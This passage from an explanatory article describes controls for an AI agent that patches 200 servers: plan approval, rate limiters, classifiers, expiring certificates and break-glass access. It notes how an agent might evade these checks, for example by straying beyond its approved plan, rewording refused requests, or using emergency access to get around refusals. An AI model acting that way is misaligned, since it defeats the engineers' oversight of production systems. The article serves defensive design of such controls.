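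Microsoft points out that the main weakness of plan approval is that everything after the plan runs unchecked. This is a serious problem if the agent has a root shell, because its plan may list 14 updates, but nothing stops it from doing something else afterwards. The patch interface removes most of that freedom. Without the earlier limits, plan approval gives a company little protection.

An approval for plan 2291 doesn't cover a rollback, another package or a server that has changed since Monday. A refusal should hold for the rest of the night. If an engineer refuses a rollback on db-031, the rate limiter issues no more permits for that server until morning, so the agent can't reword the request and try again.

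The harness shouldn't treat past approvals as a reason to stop asking for approval. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. An engineer who has approved ten rollbacks in a row may no longer be reading the requests.

### When the approver is asleep

The canary group's results are complete at 02:30, when the engineer who approved the plan is in bed. In Microsoft's example, the alert arrives at 3:47 AM "while you sleep" and you press Approve a few lines later, but there is no account of how someone asleep can approve an action.

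The simplest answer is to stop and leave the remaining servers for the following week. Stopping must also be the default when nobody replies, because if silence counts as consent, nobody has approved the action. Unanswered requests should expire when the maintenance window closes. Otherwise, an engineer who wakes at 07:30 and approves a request from 02:40 could reboot a database just as customers start work.

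Someone woken by the agent can check the current state of the servers and log in to repair them, but she arrives without context and will want to go back to bed. If the agent wakes her for every full disk, she will get the same approval fatigue from phone alerts as from terminal prompts. The company should call her only if waiting does harm, for example when a live service is down or a rollback has failed.

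A classifier can review an action within seconds at any hour, but coding agents don't necessarily use one for night jobs by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs start in manual mode. A company that wants the classifier at night has to turn it on.

Microsoft is building a more specialised automatic approver. According to its engineering account, Azure SRE Agent can currently read freely, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. The product documentation also offers an autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes without asking. Microsoft considers the approval rule safe but crude, since it treats restarting a test machine like restarting a critical one. Under the new design, a guard outside the agent's control scores each action on the operation, the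 target and the evidence. Low-risk actions with up-to-date evidence proceed, and the others wait for a person's approval.

Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no scores, thresholds or results. Applied to the company's servers, it might work like this:

| Operation | Target | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and reboot | web-014, one of 40 identical servers | Canary group healthy one minute ago | Proceed |
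| Install and reboot | web-014 | No monitoring results for ten minutes | Wait |
| Reboot | A test server with no connections today | Connection count from the network | Proceed |
| Reboot | billing-test | Connections from live billing today | Wait |

A guard that reads only the command text couldn't sort these rows into the right pairs. The evidence has to come from the monitoring system and the network, because an agent can get its own evidence wrong, as Microsoft's agent did when it shut down a virtual machine by mistake. With only five operations to judge, the company can write most of this scoring as fixed rules and avoid a model's uncertain judgement.

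The engineer can include those rules in what she approves on Monday afternoon. Her approval then means "continue if all five canaries are healthy at 02:30, otherwise stop", and the rate limiter applies it while she sleeps. This lets her make the decision while she is awake and in no hurry. She can't foresee every fault, so any result the rule doesn't mention also stops the run.

| Answer | Advantage | Weakness | Use at the company |
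|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan by day | A rested engineer reads one document | She can't foresee every fault | Every routine patching night |
| Stop | The remaining servers stay as they were | A known security hole stays open | Any bad, missing or unexpected result |
| Wake someone | A person can inspect and repair the servers | She is tired and will tolerate few calls | A live service is down or a rollback has failed |
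| Let a classifier decide | It answers within seconds at any hour | It often allows ordinary commands on the wrong target | An extra check on the read-only diagnosis session |

If the company would rather have a person judge the canary results, it can split the rollout over two Tuesdays, which it might do anyway to catch slow faults. The engineer then decides during the day, with a week of results available.

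The company can also test its approvers much as Anthropic tested its own. Every month or so, the security team submits a plan with a planted mistake, such as a live database on the list of test machines, and the plan signer is set to reject it even if an engineer approves it. A dozen drills a year are too few to measure reliably how often engineers miss mistakes, but if they approve three faulty plans in a row, the company knows they have stopped reading the form.

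## What the restrictions cost and how to choose among them

Every restriction described so far can also stop a patch the company needs. An update may fail at 02:40 because the agent lacks one permission, or an urgent fix may come out on a Wednesday and wait six days for the next window. The company has to weigh these failures and delays against the damage the restrictions prevent.

### Failed jobs and extra machinery

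Jobs fail because nobody can foresee every right that an update will need. For example, the company's plan signer refuses any plan that removes a package. This rule is usually sensible, but it blocks an update when a supplier has replaced one package with another and the original has to be removed. All 200 servers follow the rule, so every server with that package misses the update on the same night.

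Engineers can find some of these gaps in advance. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing access rules much as programmers test software. The tester writes down what a role has to do, tries a range of actions, and compares the results with the expected ones. The company could run these tests on spare copies of its servers, including one with a full disk and one with a failing package script. Some tests should request actions that the rules ought to refuse, since a rule that permits everything would pass all the others.

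When the patch interface refuses a request, somebody has to find out why. Barrett and colleagues advise giving a caller with very few privileges no explanation, because the reasons can help an attacker work out the rules. A caller with slightly more privileges can get a reference number to pass to the security team. The agent should get only the number, since an explanation would help it look for a way around the rule.

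The restrictions also make patching depend on the company's snapshot server, rate limiter, gateway, certificate authority, log server and monitoring system. If each works in 99.5 per cent of windows and they fail independently, all six work in about 97 per cent (0.995⁶), so the company would miss about three windows every two years. Engineers also have to build these systems and keep them patched. Barrett and colleagues warn that detailed access rules can become overwhelming without tools that show who has access to what.

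With these restrictions in place, the maintenance agent has little left to decide. The plan specifies the packages, the rate limiter sets the pace, and the rules approved on Monday determine whether to continue. A short script could send the same requests, and text in a log couldn't manipulate it. An agent is still valuable for investigating, but it now does that in the diagnosis session, which can't change the servers. A company with few engineers should seriously consider having a script do the patching and an agent explain the failures.

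### Noyan's measurement of the trade-off

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much access a company can remove before its agents can no longer do their work. The experiment used 600 office tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 rights it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

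Noyan weighted each right 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so an agent holding all 15 scored 31 points. One restriction limited agents to the rights of their department. The other used a small model, trained on 500 of the tasks, to predict the necessary rights from a task's description. Noyan tested both on the remaining 100 tasks.

| Restriction | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks short of a needed right |
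|---|---|---|
| None (all 15 rights) | 0% | 0% |
| By department | 27.9% | 2% |
| By task | 84.2% | 21% |
| By department and task | 84.4% | 23% |

The percentages in the middle column can make a restriction look more useful than it is. They measure improvement over an agent that holds every right, which is an easy baseline to beat, and they count rights removed by mistake as successes. Adding the department limit to the task limit raised the percentage by only 0.2 points, entirely by removing two rights that the tasks needed.

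The task limit removed nearly all the unnecessary access. After both restrictions, an agent held rights worth an average of 4.85 points per task, of which only 0.53 were excess. But almost a quarter of the tasks lacked some access they needed. Because the test covered only 100 tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 32 per cent.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10 per cent of tasks could lack a right they needed, and on average at least 90 per cent of the rights granted had to be necessary. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given the same job, left only 11 per cent of tasks without a right they needed at its main setting, but it granted more unnecessary rights.

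A fixed rule helped more than any adjustment to the small model. When Noyan replaced the model's decision about outside email with a list of permitted cases, the share of tasks granted too few permissions fell from 21 to 18 per cent, and the grants became more accurate.

Noyan also tried banning dangerous pairs of rights, such as reading a database and making web requests. Without the task limit, these bans blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which never used both rights in a banned pair. Noyan suggests applying such a ban only when an agent tries to use the second right, but did not test this.

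The results only partly apply to patching. Office tasks vary so much that a model has to guess the rights for each one, whereas patching repeats the same few operations, so an engineer can list the rights by hand. The company's failure rate should therefore be well below 23 per cent, which would mean 12 failed windows a year. But a missing right has worse consequences at night, because an office worker can grant it in minutes, while at 02:40 either the job waits or someone has to be woken.

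The measure of risk also fits servers badly. Noyan's score falls by a fixed amount for each right removed, as if the rights were independent. On a server, the right to install any package includes practically every other right, so removing the other 14 would achieve almost nothing. Finally, every task in the experiment was legitimate, so the results show how much access an attacker would have lost but not whether any attack would have failed.

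### How long a patch can wait

With a weekly patch window, a fix released at a random moment waits three and a half days on average and seven at most. If the company patches 20 servers one Tuesday and the other 180 the next, those 180 wait ten and a half days on average.

Many organisations take far longer. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 a year earlier. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop also reports that Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 fixed a record 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206 set in June. An engineer who approves plans may soon have much longer ones to read.

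Attackers usually take longer than a week to exploit a published flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, counting only flaws that attackers eventually used. But for 23.43 per cent of those flaws, there was evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication. CyberScoop gives the total as 495, which makes about 116 such flaws in six months.

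Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Rapid7 and VulnCheck both sell security products and benefit from alarm, but VulnCheck also reports less alarming figures. The share of flaws attacked by publication day was higher in 2025, at 28.93 per cent, and early attacks have grown more slowly than the number of published flaws.

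VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that Google's *M-Trends 2026* puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days. The figure is negative because attacks often begin before a patch exists. VulnCheck's median of 80 days can also be true, since a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can greatly lower a mean. No patching schedule prevents those early attacks, but a slow one lets them continue after a patch is available.

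In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), issued a directive under which patching deadlines for United States federal civilian agencies now vary with risk. The deadline depends on whether the vulnerable machine is open to the public, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attack gives total or partial control.

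If every answer indicates the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, and the least urgent can wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies must adopt these deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which sets security rules for cloud services used by the US government, makes matching rules mandatory on the same date.

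The directive doesn't bind private companies, though CISA encourages them to follow its approach. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow.

A weekly window can't reliably meet a three-day deadline. If the three days can start at any time of the week, they include the next Tuesday window only 43 per cent of the time. A 14-day deadline is easy to meet if the company patches all 200 servers in one night, but leaves no margin for delay if it spreads the patching over two weeks.

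According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA also advises agencies that may already have intruders to save the contents of memory before patching, since they disappear when a computer powers off. An agent that installed the fix and rebooted at once would destroy that evidence on every server it patched. For flaws that may have let intruders in, the rate limiter should issue no permits until an engineer confirms that she has the evidence.

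### The PHP fixes of October 2026

The programming language PHP powers about 70 per cent of websites. On Wednesday 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first observed attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release.

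Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. A company that sorts flaws by risk therefore has to keep reviewing the ones it has put off fixing.

The next window at the company with 200 servers opened on Tuesday 27 October, almost five and a half days after the release. Some administrators tried to gain time by changing PHP's settings. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of these stopgaps and includes a reply from Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, who said that patching was the only mitigation.

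Many operators spent that Wednesday on basic questions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) lists them as whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package, and how to tell that it had landed. The patch interface can answer most of this quickly. Suppose it had been in place, and 60 of the 200 servers ran PHP:

1. Two engineers open a planning slot in the maintenance calendar. The agent sends "status" to all 200 servers and finds the 60 from their package versions. An engineer checks separately for copies inside containers or built by hand, which the package list misses.
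2. Once Ubuntu publishes the fixed packages, an engineer adds them to a copy of the last approved snapshot and changes nothing else. The trial then has only one change to test.
3. She saves the memory of the servers most exposed to the internet.
4. Both engineers approve a plan for the 60 servers and enter an emergency window in the calendar. The certificate authority checks it as it would any other window.
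5. The agent patches five canaries in ten minutes and the engineers watch them for another ten. The remaining 55 servers follow in three groups, five minutes apart. The whole run takes 35 minutes.
6. A last round of "status" requests confirms the new versions, and the engineers check that PHP has restarted.

The agent has no more rights in this emergency than it normally does. The engineers changed only the hour, the package list and the observation time. They also opened the patch window themselves, because an agent that could declare an emergency could patch at any time, and an attacker could try to persuade it to declare one.

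Ten minutes of observation will miss slow faults, so the company needs a reason to accept that risk. Let *h* be the chance per day that attackers break in through the flaw, *d* the number of days slower checks would delay the update, and *I* the cost of a break-in. Let *b* be the chance that a hurried update causes an outage that slower checks would have prevented, and *O* the cost of that outage. Hurrying is worthwhile if *h* × *d* × *I* is greater than *b* × *O*.

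If a break-in costs 20 times as much as an outage, *b* is 5 per cent and the delay is five and a half days, the company should hurry whenever the daily chance of a break-in exceeds about 1 in 2,200. These inputs are guesses, but the chance was surely above that threshold for an unpatched public PHP server in late October. It is probably below the threshold for a flaw that only a logged-in employee can reach.

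An urgent headline doesn't always mean there is a patch to install. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* a further flaw that would not get an emergency patch. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker had written that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted, but that can't settle the question, because many sites may have escaped only by patching so quickly.

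### Break-glass access

An emergency may also break the patching system itself. Break-glass access gives someone another way into the servers if, for example, a faulty update makes the certificate authority reject every request on the day of a PHP fix.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that emergency access generally be limited to the reliability engineers responsible for keeping the service running. They also advise organisations to monitor every use closely and to have the teams that run production test the mechanism regularly. The company with 200 servers should test its emergency login with the gateway and the certificate authority switched off. Otherwise, the test may succeed only because the login has a hidden dependency on one of them.

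A team can review the past week's emergency logins at its weekly meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a system they don't need. Having to explain each login also encourages engineers to improve the normal tools rather than rely on emergency access. A central team looks across teams' records for outside intruders, who may leave only one or two odd events in each. Google links logged events to a ticket or bug number, so a program can check whether the access matched the case.

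Barrett and colleagues discuss only people, and their safeguards would work poorly on an AI agent. Engineers dislike having to justify an unnecessary login to their colleagues, but an agent has no such reluctance and can produce a plausible justification for anything. An agent that treats each refusal as a problem to solve would also find that break-glass access gets around all of them. Emergencies are when monitoring is most likely to be missing, the situation in which Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine it should have left alone.

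The best argument for giving an agent this access is speed. The agent can respond in seconds, whereas an engineer may need half an hour to wake up, log in and understand the problem. If the company can name an emergency action that is worth taking that quickly, it should add that action to the patch interface, with its own limits. The interface already includes rollback for this reason. Nobody can set limits in advance for an emergency they didn't foresee, so a person should handle those cases.

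### Stronger limits or automatic review

Microsoft and Anthropic both think that constant approval prompts fail, but they focus mainly on different replacements. Microsoft argues that if a person has to approve every meaningful action, the agent has only changed how that person does the work. It prefers limits outside the agent's reach, enforced by fixed rules where possible. Microsoft expects better models to make fewer mistakes, but not to reduce the damage each remaining mistake can do.

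Anthropic relies more on a classifier that reviews each action, and its classifier caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did. A classifier takes much less work to adopt because nobody has to list the permitted operations or build a patch interface. It can also evaluate commands that no engineer anticipated.

The two positions overlap in practice. Microsoft is building an automatic guard and cites Anthropic's auto mode as a step in the same direction, but in the meantime it requires a person to approve every change. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes production changes.

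The choice depends largely on whether engineers can list in advance the actions the agent will need. They can for patching, so fixed limits are worth the work. They usually can't for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, so a classifier and an isolated environment are more useful there. A limit that is too tight causes a failed job that somebody sees in the morning, but if a classifier misses a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a backup, the damage may go unnoticed until someone needs that backup.

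Surveys suggest that many companies have neither approach firmly in place. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that 70 per cent of respondents let AI take decisions or actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. While 84 per cent said they could see how their AI systems access data, only 49 per cent could audit every action an agent takes.

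Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 69 per cent of respondents thought limiting AI's access mattered more than trying to predict every threat. Yet only 25 per cent named a defined list of permitted actions among their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Both results suit Illumio, because a gap between what customers believe and what they do is a reason to buy its products. The answers are also opinions and recollections, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm.

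Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, offers a believable explanation for the gap. Companies struggle to say what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt useful work, so they plan to add limits later and rarely do. He also says that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. The company should name an owner who is accountable for its patching agent, even if no regulator requires it.

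*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 heads of security by the security company Trellix, in which detecting and responding to risks from AI agents took 15 hours on average. At that speed, the company would deal with a mistake made at 02:40 at about 17:40, long after the agent had finished with all 200 servers. Limits that act during the run are therefore much more valuable than an investigation afterwards.

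### Choices for the 200 servers

The table lists what the company allows for each kind of work. How strict the rules are depends on how much damage a mistake could do and how easily an engineer could reverse it.

| Work | Right | Duration | Approver | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | "status" for the maintenance agent; filtered logs for the diagnosis session | The window or planning slot; one session for diagnosis | Nobody | Report the result as unknown and treat the server as unhealthy |
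| Routine patch | "apply" with a signed plan | A 30-minute certificate for each batch | One engineer, the day before | Stop; unpatched servers wait a week |
| Reboot | "reboot", only if the plan includes it | A one-minute permit for each server | Covered by the plan | Stop the batch; an engineer restarts the server through the cloud provider |
| Database host | "apply" for one host at a time, after a backup check | A separate 30-minute certificate | One engineer and the database's owner | No automatic rollback; wake the database engineer |
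| Emergency patch | "apply" with a plan for the urgent fix only | An emergency window of up to two hours | Two engineers, who stay to watch | Take the affected service offline and continue by hand |
| Deletion | None | None | An engineer does it, with a colleague's approval | The agent's request ends there, and nobody gets a prompt |

Database hosts get their own row because rollback may not work on them. The company also patches them last, so that any general fault in the updates appears first on servers that are easier to replace.

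A team of two or three engineers can't build all of this at once. The order below starts with the steps that remove the most risk for the least work:

1. **Take away the root key.** The agent keeps read-only access and explains failures. A script or the existing update service does the patching, a few servers at a time.
2. **Restore a backup and test the emergency login.** Any later step can go wrong in a way that requires one of them.
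3. **Add snapshots, a canary group and an automatic stop.** These protect against bad updates whether a script or an agent installs them.
4. **Build the patch interface and approve plans by day.** The agent can now patch, if the team still wants it to. The engineers should rehearse an emergency patch before they need one.
5. **Move the key and the logs to a gateway.** This gives the team a stop switch and a record that the agent can't alter.
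6. **Replace the permanent key with expiring certificates.** This step comes last because a permanent key limited to five operations is already much safer than root access that expires.

A small team could reasonably stop after the third step. No agent would make changes at night, and an engineer would still have an explanation of each failure in the morning.
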